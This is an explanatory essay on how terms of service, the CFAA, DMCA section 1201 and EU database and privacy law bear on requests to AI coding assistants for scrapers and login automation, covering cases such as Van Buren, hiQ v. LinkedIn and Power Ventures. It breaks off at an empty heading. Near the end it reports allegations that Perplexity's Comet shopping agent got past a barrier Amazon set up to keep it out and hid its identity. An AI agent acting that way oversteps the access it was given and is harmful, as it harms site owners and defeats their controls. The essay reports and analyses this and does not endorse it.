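# Terms-of-service breaches and illegality as limits on AI coding help

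## How breaking terms differs from breaking the law

Programmers sometimes ask AI coding assistants for code whose use would break a website's or software company's terms of service, such as a script that collects web pages automatically or a patch that stops a program from checking whether its user has paid. Doing what such terms forbid is a *terms breach*. By itself, a terms breach is a matter between the two parties to a contract and does not involve police or prosecutors. However, some conduct that breaks terms also violates a statute, and some of those statutes carry prison sentences. In the United States, the most relevant bodies of law are contract law; the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is the federal computer-crime statute; and section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which protects the technical locks on copyrighted works.

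Suppose the owner of a small price-comparison business asks an assistant for a script that signs in to a retailer's website every night and copies the prices and product photographs into a database. The retailer's terms forbid this kind of automated collection, known as *scraping*. If the owner runs the script under his own account, he breaks those terms and perhaps no other rule. If he runs the same script with the username and password of a stranger who never agreed to share them, he accesses the retailer's computer without permission, which is a federal crime and may also give the retailer grounds to sue. If the script also defeats a technical lock on the photographs, he commits a separate violation of copyright law.

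Only the retailer can enforce its contract. It must prove that a contract existed, that the script's owner broke it and that the breach caused a loss, all to the civil standard of more likely than not. A claim under a civil statute requires no agreement between the parties. Congress has defined a wrong, and anyone who suffers the kind of harm the statute describes may sue for money or an injunction, a court order to stop. Only the government can bring criminal charges. Prosecutors must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, including the defendant's state of mind, and the penalty is a fine or imprisonment. The CFAA and section 1201 are both civil and criminal statutes, so a single act can expose someone to a lawsuit and to prosecution.

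### How online terms become binding

A contract needs mutual assent, meaning that one side offers terms and the other accepts them. Visitors to a website sign nothing, so courts look for evidence that a visitor had notice of the terms and then did something that amounts to agreement. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) sorts the usual designs by how much the visitor must do. In a *clickwrap* agreement, the visitor ticks a box or presses a button marked "I agree". A *sign-in wrap* makes acceptance part of another step, such as registering or logging in. With *browsewrap*, by far the most common design, the terms are behind a link, often at the foot of the page, and the site's owner treats mere use of the site as acceptance.

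Courts generally enforce clickwrap and are reluctant to enforce browsewrap, according to a May 2026 overview of scraping law by the law firm Ropes & Gray. A site can still enforce browsewrap terms by proving actual notice, meaning that the visitor opened the terms or received them directly, or constructive notice, where the law treats visitors as informed because a reasonably careful person would have seen the link and opened it. A link at the top of the page is therefore more likely to give constructive notice than one in the footer. The labels alone decide little, and Atkinson points out that courts have sometimes put the wrong one on an agreement. The practical difference is large for the price-comparison script, because someone who opened an account with the retailer very likely clicked through its terms, while someone whose script reads only public pages may never have agreed to anything.

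Atkinson argues that when a bot copies a site's pages, including the terms page, the person who sent the bot has actual notice of the terms and is bound by them. He presents this argument as new. An obvious objection is that the copied page may sit unread among millions of others, in which case there is hardly a meeting of minds between that person and the site.

The legal consequences of breaking even a clearly binding term are modest. American courts normally award the injured party enough money to put it where performance would have put it. They do not add punishment, even for a deliberate breach, unless the same conduct is also a separate wrong such as fraud, and they refuse to enforce clauses that fix a payment in advance as a penalty. The law treats a contract as an allocation of costs between two parties, and a party who would rather pay for the other's loss than perform is usually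 free to do so. A retailer whose prices someone copied overnight may have lost a few cents' worth of server capacity. Unless it can prove lost sales, its more useful remedies are an injunction and closing the account, which it can do without a court.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists seven categories of conduct that the CFAA prohibits. The most important for scraping and automated logins is in 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2). A person violates this provision by deliberately accessing a protected computer "without authorization", or by going beyond the access they were given ("exceeds authorized access"), and getting information that way. A protected computer is any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, whether or not it has a password or firewall. In practice, this includes every machine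 on the internet.

The two phrases about authorisation matter most. A person acts *without authorization* when he has no permission to enter the computer at all. He *exceeds authorized access* when he has permission to enter but uses it to obtain or alter information that he is "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

A first offence under this subsection carries up to one year in prison. The maximum is five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or a tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. The owner of a price-comparison business would almost automatically meet the first of these conditions. The maximum is ten years for an offender with an earlier conviction for computer crime.

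Private parties can sue over the same conduct within two years, but they must show one of five factors. Four of these concern medical care, physical injury, public health or safety, and damage to federal government computers, so an ordinary company has to rely on the fifth, which is a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. Loss here means the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems, plus any revenue lost or costs incurred because service was interrupted. A retailer would therefore struggle to reach $5,000 by citing only the commercial value of the prices that somebody copied.

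### *Van Buren v. United States*

Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about whether a person exceeds authorised access by using legitimate access for a forbidden purpose. If so, any website can in effect make it a federal crime to break its terms of service. The U.S. Supreme Court settled most of that disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked Andrew Albo for a personal loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took it to the sheriff's office, and the FBI then used him to find out how far Van Buren would go for money. Albo offered Van Buren around $5,000 to search the state's law-enforcement database for a licence plate that supposedly belonged to a woman Albo had met, to learn whether she was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid credentials, though he knew his department allowed such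 searches only for law-enforcement purposes. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorised access, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Barrett's majority opinion rests largely on the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". She took it to refer to the only manner of obtaining information that the definition has already mentioned, which is through a computer the person may use. The question is then whether the person could obtain that information on that computer at all. In her example, an employee who may open Folder Y does not violate the statute by opening it for a bad reason, but an employee with no access to Folder X violates it by getting in. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry and applied it to both halves of the subsection, asking whether a person can enter the computer and whether he can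 enter a given part of it, regardless of his motive.

She found support in the statute's history and structure. The 1984 version referred to an insider's purpose in using his access, but Congress later removed that reference. The statute's definitions of damage and loss concern the kind of technical harm hackers cause, and the licence-plate search caused none.

The majority also concluded that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Many employers allow only business use of work computers, so an employee who read the news on one would commit a federal crime. Many websites admit only users who accept their terms, so it would also be a crime to break those terms by embellishing a dating profile or using a pseudonym on Facebook. The government suggested that other words in the statute might limit prosecutions, but its charging policy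 at the time stated only that a case based solely on terms of service "may not be warranted". Barrett also objected that liability would depend on how a rule was worded. If one police department forbade officers to *consult* a database for private purposes and another forbade them to *use information from it* for private purposes, only officers who broke the first rule would be criminals on the government's reading, though both rules target the same behaviour.

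Justice Thomas, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito, thought that Congress had applied an old rule of property to computers. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride, and permission to enter land for one purpose does not cover entry for another. He also found the results of the majority's reading strange. Under their reading, an employee who plays solitaire commits a crime if the employer has put the games folder off limits, while a scientist with legitimate access to atomic-weapons blueprints does not exceed authorised access when he takes them for an unfriendly nation. These examples show that a test based only on whether someone may access the material is crude. They are weaker as a reason to read terms of service into the statute, since the scientist could be charged under other laws.

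The majority did not decide what counts as a gate. In footnote 8 the Court left open whether only technological, or "code-based", limits matter or whether limits in contracts and policies matter too, which is the central question for terms of service. A term that lets visitors use the retailer's prices for personal shopping only restricts purpose, and after *Van Buren* a customer who ignores it does not exceed authorised access. A term that bars all automated programs from the site looks more like a closed gate, and the footnote leaves a prosecutor or a plaintiff room to argue that it is one. Other parts of the opinion weigh against that argument. In footnote 9 the Court compared authorisation to a check of the user's credentials, and if a written term alone could close a gate, criminal liability would again depend on how private companies draft their documents. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme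 Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, called the decision a major victory for those who favour a narrow reading, but conceded that it "doesn't answer everything". He had urged the Court to adopt the code-based test in his own brief.

### The 2022 charging policy

Federal prosecutors have largely adopted the code-based answer. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy has let them charge a defendant with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration, rather than a contract or an employee policy, divides the computer into areas, and only if he knowingly entered an area that was closed to him unconditionally. They may not bring such a case solely because someone violated an access restriction in the terms of a web service open to the general public. This includes sites with free or paid registration, as long as no person has to approve the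 account. When it announced the policy, the department said that conduct such as creating fictional accounts on hiring or rental websites, or paying bills on an office computer, does not by itself warrant federal charges.

The department does not accept that a user's authorisation ends automatically when he breaks a site's terms. But once the site's owner expressly revokes permission, for example in an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter that the user receives and understands, prosecutors will treat his later access as unauthorised. Technical barriers, even ones that fail, may help prove that the defendant knew he was not allowed in. The policy also directs prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research, which means testing for flaws chiefly to improve security and in a way designed to avoid harm.

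The policy is guidance for government lawyers, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, written by lawyers, points out that the policy also does not affect civil suits under the CFAA or state computer-access laws. The retailer could still sue over conduct that no federal prosecutor would charge, and in that suit it would face the question in footnote 8 afresh.

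### Section 1201 and technical locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 added Section 1201 to the Copyright Act. The section contains three prohibitions, one on an act and two on tools. *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, the U.S. Copyright Office's official text of the chapter, opens with the ban on the act: no person shall "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Such a measure is called an *access control*. One example is the encryption on a film disc, which a player must unlock before anyone can watch. Circumventing an access control means decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing or disabling the control, without the copyright owner's authority.

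Section 1201(a)(2) prohibits trafficking in tools for circumventing access controls, which includes making, importing, offering to the public or providing a technology, product or service of that kind. Section 1201(b) does the same for tools against copy controls, which may let a person open a work but restrict copying or some other use that the law reserves to the copyright owner. A tool falls under these bans if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has only limited commercially significant use apart from circumvention, or if someone knowingly markets it for that purpose. Congress did not ban the act of circumventing a copy control, so a person who does that is liable under ordinary copyright law if the copying infringes.

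The trafficking bans matter particularly to anyone who writes code for other people, because under section 1201 making the tool can itself be the violation, before anyone has used it. By contrast, a breach of the retailer's terms and an unauthorised entry into its computer happen when somebody runs the script. Ropes & Gray warns that a scraper who bypasses authentication requirements or anti-bot measures could also face a claim under section 1201.

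A person injured by a violation may sue and, without proving what the violation cost, choose statutory damages instead of actual losses and the violator's profits. According to the text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing service, statutory damages are $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product, component or offer. If a court counted every copy of a tool separately, the maker of a hundred copies would owe between $20,000 and $250,000.

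The criminal provision, section 1204, is narrower. It applies only to wilful violations committed for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and it excludes non-profit libraries, archives, educational institutions and public broadcasters. A first offence carries a fine of up to $500,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and these maximums double for later offences. A reader who breaks the lock on an e-book he has bought, only to read it on another device, would normally risk a civil claim but not prosecution. He would not risk the civil claim either if he were covered by one of the exemptions the government grants every three years.

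### What governs the assistant's answer

A coding assistant does not apply these laws directly. Its vendor decides how far they should shape its answers, and implements that decision in several layers. The *usage policy* is the vendor's contract with its customers and sets out what they may not do with the product. A user who ignores it breaches the vendor's terms, separately from any wrong to the retailer, and may lose their account. A *behaviour specification*, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its model Claude, describes how the model should respond. Developers train the model to follow this description by reinforcing some kinds of answer over others, but the training is imperfect, and the model may still help with a request in one wording and decline it in another. *Real-time classifiers* are separate models that check requests and answers and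 can block those in a forbidden category, even where the main model would have helped.

All of these layers work mainly from the conversation and any files the user has shared. That information may settle few of the legal questions about the price-comparison script. The assistant usually does not know whose password the settings file will hold, what its owner clicked when he opened the account, or whether the retailer has since written to tell him to stop, though the user may.

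## Writing a scraper for public pages whose terms forbid it

Suppose the owner of the price-comparison business stops using the login. His new script opens only public product pages and saves each price to a spreadsheet every night. The retailer's terms still ban automated collection. A job seeker might ask an assistant for nearly the same script to gather vacancies from a job board.

A beginner could write this kind of scraper. It requests a page, extracts a number or a job title from the markup and writes it to a file. It doesn't bypass any access controls, and the same code would work on a site that welcomes scrapers. Whether the user is doing anything unlawful depends mostly on what he has agreed to, what he collects and where he lives. In the best-known American case about this kind of scraping, which ran from 2017 to 2022, the data company hiQ Labs, which had scraped the networking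 site LinkedIn, did well under the computer-crime statute but badly under contract law.

### hiQ v. LinkedIn and the CFAA

hiQ sold employers analyses of their own staff. One product predicted which employees a rival was likely to recruit, and another summarised the skills of a workforce. hiQ took most of its data from LinkedIn profiles that members had made visible to everyone. LinkedIn employees attended hiQ's conferences for years, spoke at them and accepted awards there. In May 2017, while LinkedIn was developing a similar product of its own, it sent hiQ a letter demanding that the scraping stop and asserting that any further access would violate the CFAA and other laws.

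hiQ sued. It claimed that LinkedIn was wrongfully interfering with its contracts with customers such as eBay and Capital One, and LinkedIn answered that the CFAA made the scraping illegal anyway. A federal district court in California ordered LinkedIn to let hiQ keep scraping public profiles while the case went on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that order in 2019. The Supreme Court then told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*, and in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reached the same result.

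The central question in Judge Marsha Berzon's opinion is what it means to access a computer "without authorization". She reasoned that authorisation makes sense only where access is restricted to begin with. If anyone may enter by default, a visitor who ignores a ban has not entered without authorisation in the statute's sense. She divided computers into those open to the general public, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. She put public LinkedIn profiles in the first group. *Van Buren* describes access as a gate that is either up or down, and a public web page has no gate.

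The statute's history supported Berzon. In 1984 Congress compared the offence to breaking and entering, and the computers the statute first protected were all closed to the public. She also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute narrowly. LinkedIn cited two earlier Ninth Circuit decisions against people who had kept using a system after losing permission, but both concerned data behind passwords.

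The ruling is less final than people often assume. hiQ sought a preliminary injunction, and because the court thought hiQ would probably go out of business without one, hiQ had to raise only "serious questions" about the merits. The court concluded that collecting publicly available data likely does not violate the CFAA. It did not hold that scraping public pages is lawful in general, and it listed other claims a site's owner might still bring, including copyright infringement, breach of contract and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's movable property, in this case the owner's servers).

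Courts have disagreed about how much harm a trespass claim requires. In 2000 a California federal court found that eBay would probably win against an auction-comparison site without showing physical damage, but in 2003 the California Supreme Court required actual or threatened injury to the property. A script that fetches a few hundred pages overnight would rarely cause such injury.

### The contract ruling and the settlement

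hiQ had wound down its business by 2019 despite the injunction. The case went back to Judge Edward Chen, who had granted the injunction. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether hiQ had broken LinkedIn's User Agreement. hiQ had accepted the agreement when it bought advertising and signed up for subscriptions on the site, and had known since at least 2015 that the agreement prohibited scraping.

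hiQ argued that the agreement was ambiguous, since it also warned members that others could "see, copy and use" what they shared. Chen found no contradiction. A warning to members that strangers may copy their data does not give strangers permission to copy it by a prohibited method. hiQ pointed out that LinkedIn rarely pursued people who scraped public profiles and had itself scraped competitors' sites. Chen answered that such evidence cannot reverse the plain words of a contract. hiQ also argued that the ban was unfairly broad, because every browser copies a page in order to display it. He replied that no reasonable user would read the agreement as forbidding people to visit the site.

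He therefore concluded that hiQ's scraping breached the agreement. The fake accounts that hiQ had told its contractors to create for checking profiles by hand also breached it. hiQ objected that the fake accounts had cost LinkedIn nothing, but California law allows nominal damages for a breach that causes no appreciable harm. Someone running a small scraper in California therefore cannot rely entirely on the retailer's inability to show a loss.

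Chen entered judgment for LinkedIn over the fake accounts but not over the scraping, though lawyers, including Ropes & Gray, often describe the ruling as a contract victory for LinkedIn. He refused judgment on the scraping because a jury might accept one of two defences. Under *waiver*, a party loses a contractual right by acting as though it has given it up. Under *estoppel*, a party cannot enforce a right after leading the other side to rely on its acquiescence. Several LinkedIn employees had speculated by email in October 2014 that hiQ might be scraping the site, yet LinkedIn took no legal action for years and let its staff attend hiQ's conferences. A retailer that has knowingly tolerated a particular comparison site for years could face the same defences.

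Chen also rejected all of hiQ's claims against LinkedIn, for a reason unrelated to scraping. The harm hiQ complained of came from LinkedIn's letter, and California law protects letters that a party sends in good faith while seriously considering a lawsuit.

In December 2022 hiQ Labs and LinkedIn filed a *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, which the court later entered. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on automated access to LinkedIn, "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not". It had to delete the profile data and all the software it had written to collect or use that data, including copies downloaded from its code repositories. hiQ also conceded that LinkedIn could establish civil liability under the CFAA, both for hiQ's data collection and for its use of fake accounts to enter password-protected pages.

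That concession carries little legal weight, though it seems to contradict the Ninth Circuit. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) explains that these points set no precedent because the parties agreed to them and no court found them. ZwillGen, another law firm, says the same. hiQ was also defunct by then, so it had little reason to hold out for better wording.

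hiQ could do well on one question and badly on the other because the courts were looking at different facts. For the CFAA, what mattered was how LinkedIn had set up its pages, and anyone with a browser could open them. For the contract claim, what mattered was what hiQ had promised. A company can promise not to do something that would otherwise be perfectly lawful, and hiQ did so when it signed up to advertise.

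### Scraping without being logged in

hiQ's promise covered scraping of every kind. Meta's terms for Facebook and Instagram turned out to cover less. Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli firm that is one of the largest scraping companies in the world, and the case also came before Chen. Bright Data had opened corporate accounts on both services, mainly for marketing, and had agreed to their terms in doing so, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta v. Bright Data Ruling Has Important Implications for Webscraping Activities*. Facebook's terms prohibited collecting data by automated means. On the face of it, Bright Data was in hiQ's position.

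Meta argued that the ban applied whether or not the scraper was logged in. Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection* recounts Meta's theory that anyone who visits Facebook "uses" it, because the visitor's browser sends a request to Meta's servers. In January 2024 Chen rejected that reading and granted Bright Data summary judgment on the contract claim. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data* quotes his conclusion that Bright Data had engaged only in "logged-out scraping of public data" and so had not broken the terms, either while it held accounts or after it closed them. Meta also relied, unsuccessfully, on a clause that, in Quinn Emanuel's description, purported to ban scraping in perpetuity.

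The decision surprised scraping lawyers because Judge Chen had earlier ruled against hiQ. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* (2024), calls it a bombshell. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because the contracts differed. LinkedIn's agreement banned scraping "through any means" and expressly covered people who merely accessed its services, as well as members. Chen read Meta's terms as rules for people using their accounts. A company that dislikes the result can redraft its terms, but the new terms bind only people who accept them.

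Chen let Meta pursue a claim that Bright Data had interfered with Meta's contracts by selling scraped data to companies whose Meta account terms barred them from scraping. Meta dropped the case the following month, so no appeals court reviewed his reading.

### Whether copyright law displaces the terms

Even a scraper who agreed to clear terms can raise another defence, called *preemption*. Section 301 of the Copyright Act prevents states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. If a site's terms only forbid copying, a court may treat the site's contract claim as equivalent to a copyright claim and dismiss it.

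Courts disagree about whether copyright law overrides contract terms that restrict copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone directory on disc, although copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a contract binds only the people who make it, while copyright binds everyone. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an unpublished decision, the Second Circuit held that copyright law overrode a website's terms against copying the song lyrics on its pages.

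In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Judge William Alsup, of the same California court as Chen, applied the idea to scraping. X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data for collecting public posts and selling them. Alsup dismissed the complaint in May 2024. He held that X had not plausibly alleged that the scraping harmed its servers, and that its claims over copying and selling the posts conflicted with federal copyright law. X's users own the copyright in what they write and give X only a non-exclusive licence, so X has no right under copyright law to stop others from copying their posts. Enforcing X's terms would have let it control copying of work it did not own, charge for uses that copyright law treats as fair, and restrict access to facts that nobody owns.

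The reasoning fits a job board well, since employers write the advertisements and the board only displays them. A retailer is in a stronger position over descriptions and photographs it made itself. Copyright does not protect bare prices, because they are facts, so the owner of the comparison site has a reasonable preemption defence if he takes only prices. He cannot rely on it, because other judges need not follow a district court and an appeals court might well follow *ProCD* instead.

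Reddit's June 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic raises the same issue. Reddit alleges that Anthropic used its data without permission to train AI models. According to Ropes & Gray, Reddit alleges that Anthropic declined to sign a licence for the interface through which Reddit supplies data to AI companies, but kept using it. Reddit also accuses Anthropic of ignoring its instructions to bots and bypassing its traffic limits. The claims include breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels. Reddit does not own its users' posts and so brought no copyright claim, which makes preemption a natural defence to the parts of the case that are really about copying. The May 2026 overview reports no ruling on the allegations.

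### Notice through a bot, and robots.txt

A site must first prove notice before it can hold a scraper who has never opened an account to its terms. Atkinson proposes counting the bot's copy of the terms page as notice, which would make this easy. The site could use its server logs to prove that the bot fetched the page, and the operator could no longer claim never to have seen the link in the footer.

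The *hiQ* litigation supports the objection that nobody may have read the copy. hiQ wanted Judge Chen to hold that LinkedIn had known about the scraping since 2014, because its employees had discussed it by email, but he would not decide that without a trial. Under California law, an employee's knowledge counts as the employer's only if the employee had a duty to pass it on, and LinkedIn disputed that these employees did. If a company may not know what its own staff wrote to each other, it is hard to see why a man with a spreadsheet automatically knows what is on a page that his script stored and nobody opened.

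The proposal is more persuasive for large commercial crawlers. A firm that scrapes thousands of sites knows that many of them prohibit it, and a court could reasonably find constructive notice if the firm deliberately avoided reading their terms. A site must still show that the firm agreed to its terms, and *Register.com v. Verio* (2004) helps it do so. Verio, a web-services firm, queried Register.com's database every day and received the terms with each response. The Second Circuit held that a company that keeps taking the data in full knowledge of the terms has accepted them.

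Someone who tells an AI assistant that a site's terms ban scraping, or asks it to summarise the terms, has actual notice of them. The saved conversation could prove this, which may make other evidence of notice unnecessary.

Sites also give bots instructions in *robots.txt*, a plain text file in the site's root directory that lists which parts of the site automated programs may visit. The rules can differ by program: LinkedIn's file excludes bots in general but makes exceptions for a few, such as Google's search crawler. A well-behaved crawler reads the file first and follows it, but the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, and the Ninth Circuit described compliance as voluntary.

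It is unsettled whether a robots.txt file can create a contract. Ropes & Gray cite recent scholarship for the view that it can sometimes form a *unilateral contract*, an offer accepted by acting rather than replying, or give enough notice to support a tort claim. The contract theory looks weak for an ordinary file. A line telling programs to keep out of a folder offers nothing in return for obedience, and a program that enters anyway does the opposite of what the line asks. The notice theory is stronger. LinkedIn's file warned that it strictly prohibited automated access without express permission, and an operator who has read that can hardly claim not to have known. The file may also help the user. If a retailer's terms prohibit all bots but its robots.txt allows them on the product pages, the user can argue that the retailer consented.

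### Europe

The leading European case, *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), also concerns a price-comparison business. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared the fares of low-cost airlines, and it collected Ryanair's fares automatically from the airline's site, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited automated extraction for commercial purposes. The main point of law was whether EU database law limited what Ryanair could put in those terms, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against PR Aviation on it.

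The Database Directive of 1996 protects databases in two ways. Copyright covers an original selection or arrangement of the contents. A separate *database right*, which lasts 15 years, lets makers who have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. In exchange, the directive gives lawful users some freedoms, such as taking insubstantial parts, and voids contract terms that remove these freedoms. The Court held that the freedoms apply only to databases the directive protects. If Ryanair's fares had neither kind of protection, Ryanair could restrict their use by contract as tightly as national law allowed.

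Oddly, this means the owner of an unprotected database can impose stricter terms than the owner of a protected one. It is also nearly the opposite of *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, where Alsup treated X's lack of any exclusive right over the posts as a reason not to enforce its terms. For the EU Court of Justice, the lack of protection left Ryanair free to set whatever terms it liked. A European user who ticks a box and then scrapes therefore has a weaker defence against a contract claim than an American one.

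He may also infringe the database right, even if he never agreed to the terms. The Court of Justice has held that investment in *creating* data does not count towards this right, so a retailer has a weak claim over the prices it sets. A job board that gathers and checks other people's advertisements has a stronger one. In *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021), which concerned a search engine for job advertisements, the Court added that extraction infringes only if it threatens the maker's chance of recovering its investment. A rival job board that republishes every listing might therefore infringe, but a job-seeker's private list would not.

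Collecting personal data brings further duties. Job advertisements often give a recruiter's name and direct telephone number, which remain personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) even though the recruiter published them. A business that collects them needs a legal basis, usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the recruiter's interests. It must normally tell the recruiter within a month that it holds the data, and must respond if the recruiter objects. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, which should cover someone collecting vacancies for their own job search.

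### What would change the answer for this user

Suppose the owner of the comparison site, as first described, is in California. He has no account with the retailer, never clicked "I agree", collects only prices and sends little traffic to its site. The retailer would have trouble proving that a contract exists and, even if it could, trouble proving a loss. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, he probably does not violate the CFAA, and at most he is breaking terms that may not bind him.

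An account with the retailer would weaken his position more than anything else, even if the script never logs in. He would then have agreed to the terms, and the outcome would depend on whether they cover every kind of access, as LinkedIn's did and Meta's did not. If the script does log in, or if the retailer has written to tell him to stop, his authorisation under the CFAA is again in question. If the site starts blocking him and he asks for code to get past the block, that is a different request from asking for a scraper.

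His legal risk also depends on what he collects. Copying the retailer's photographs and descriptions exposes him to a copyright claim regardless of the terms, and it weakens the argument that the retailer is using the contract to control mere facts. Collecting names and telephone numbers raises privacy law issues. If he moves the business to Amsterdam, he loses the preemption defence and has to consider the database right.

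An assistant can find out most of this by asking whether the user has an account, what he wants from each page and what he plans to do with it. It can also suggest checking whether the retailer has an official data feed, since a user who gets the prices that way, under the feed's terms, does not need the scraper.

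## Automating access behind a login or after the site has said stop

The retailer shows trade discounts only to customers who sign in, and the owner of the price-comparison business has a trade account. He asks an assistant for a script that signs in each morning with his own username and password, reads the discounts and reorders packaging when the price drops. When he opened the account, he ticked a box accepting terms that ban automated tools. A few weeks later the retailer notices the script, and its lawyers send him a cease-and-desist letter.

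Until the retailer sends a letter telling him to stop, a customer who runs a script on his own account mainly risks a contract claim. He accepted terms that ban bots, so the script breaches them from its first run, and the retailer can close his account. Under *Van Buren*, the CFAA probably does not apply, because the retailer let him in and the script opens only pages that his account can open. A court could still decide that a written ban on bots makes the access unauthorized.

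After the letter, the question is whether he still has permission to access the site at all. This is harder to answer when the program belongs to another company and the account holder has consented to its access but the service has not. Courts have disagreed about whose consent counts.

### *Facebook v. Power Ventures*

Power Ventures ran Power.com, a site that combined a person's contacts from several social networks. In December 2008 it promised $100 each to the first 100 people who recruited 100 friends. Facebook users who clicked a button marked "Yes, I do!" let Power post the promotion from their accounts, and in many cases Facebook's own system then emailed invitations to their friends.

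Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter on 1 December. It also asked Power to sign its terms for outside developers, but Power refused. When Facebook blocked Power's network address, Power switched to others and carried on. Facebook sued at the end of the month.

Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2016), Judge Susan Graber drew two rules from the court's earlier cases. First, a person can violate the CFAA by using a computer without permission or after its owner has explicitly revoked permission, and using technical tricks or a third party's help to regain access doesn't excuse him. Second, a breach of a site's terms of use, "without more", cannot create liability under the statute.

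Applying these rules, she treated Power's conduct before and after the letter differently. Before the letter, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough, so it did not violate the CFAA even if it was already breaking Facebook's terms. After the letter, that consent was no longer enough. Jones Day (2026) summarized the holding as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even where users voluntarily shared their credentials.

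Graber compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to collect jewellery from a safe-deposit box and walks into the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank may throw him out and ban him, because he needs the bank's permission to be in the building as well as his friend's permission to open the box. The bank in this example has a good reason, but under the rule a service can revoke permission for any reason, including that the visitor works for a competitor.

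Under the CFAA, ignoring a ban in a letter can lead to liability, even though the same ban in the terms has no effect. The best justification for this seemingly odd distinction is notice. Few people read terms of use, but someone who receives a letter addressed to him knows that the owner has shut him out. Power's internal emails also showed that its executives expected Facebook to block them and planned to continue.

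Facebook met the $5,000 loss requirement by counting the hours its employees had spent investigating and responding. The retailer could try the same approach. The court also held Power's chief executive, Steven Vachani, personally liable because he had directed the campaign. On remand, the district court awarded Facebook about $80,000 and a permanent injunction.

### Amazon's case against Comet

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant. When asked, the assistant can sign in to a user's Amazon account, browse products and place an order. Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco in November 2025 under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

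Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024. According to Retail Insight Network, it alleges that a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" was then placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon also alleges, PPC Land reports, that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it. In September Amazon twice told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that the access was unauthorised.

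The companies also disagreed about whether Comet had to identify itself. A browser's page requests include a *user agent string*, a short label that identifies the software to the site. Amazon wanted AI agents to identify themselves, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists Comet's failure to do so among Amazon's allegations. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's claim that a trespass involving "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful.

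Perplexity answered that an assistant working for a customer is the customer's own tool and has the same permission to shop as the customer. On this view, only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, since AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. Both companies have a plausible point about labelling agents. A site that can recognise agents can investigate the ones that misbehave, but it can also use the label to shut out a competitor whose customers are doing nothing wrong.

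On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". This was essentially the rule from *Power Ventures*, which no court had applied to an AI agent before. The order would have required Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and destroy the data they had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal.

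### The appeal

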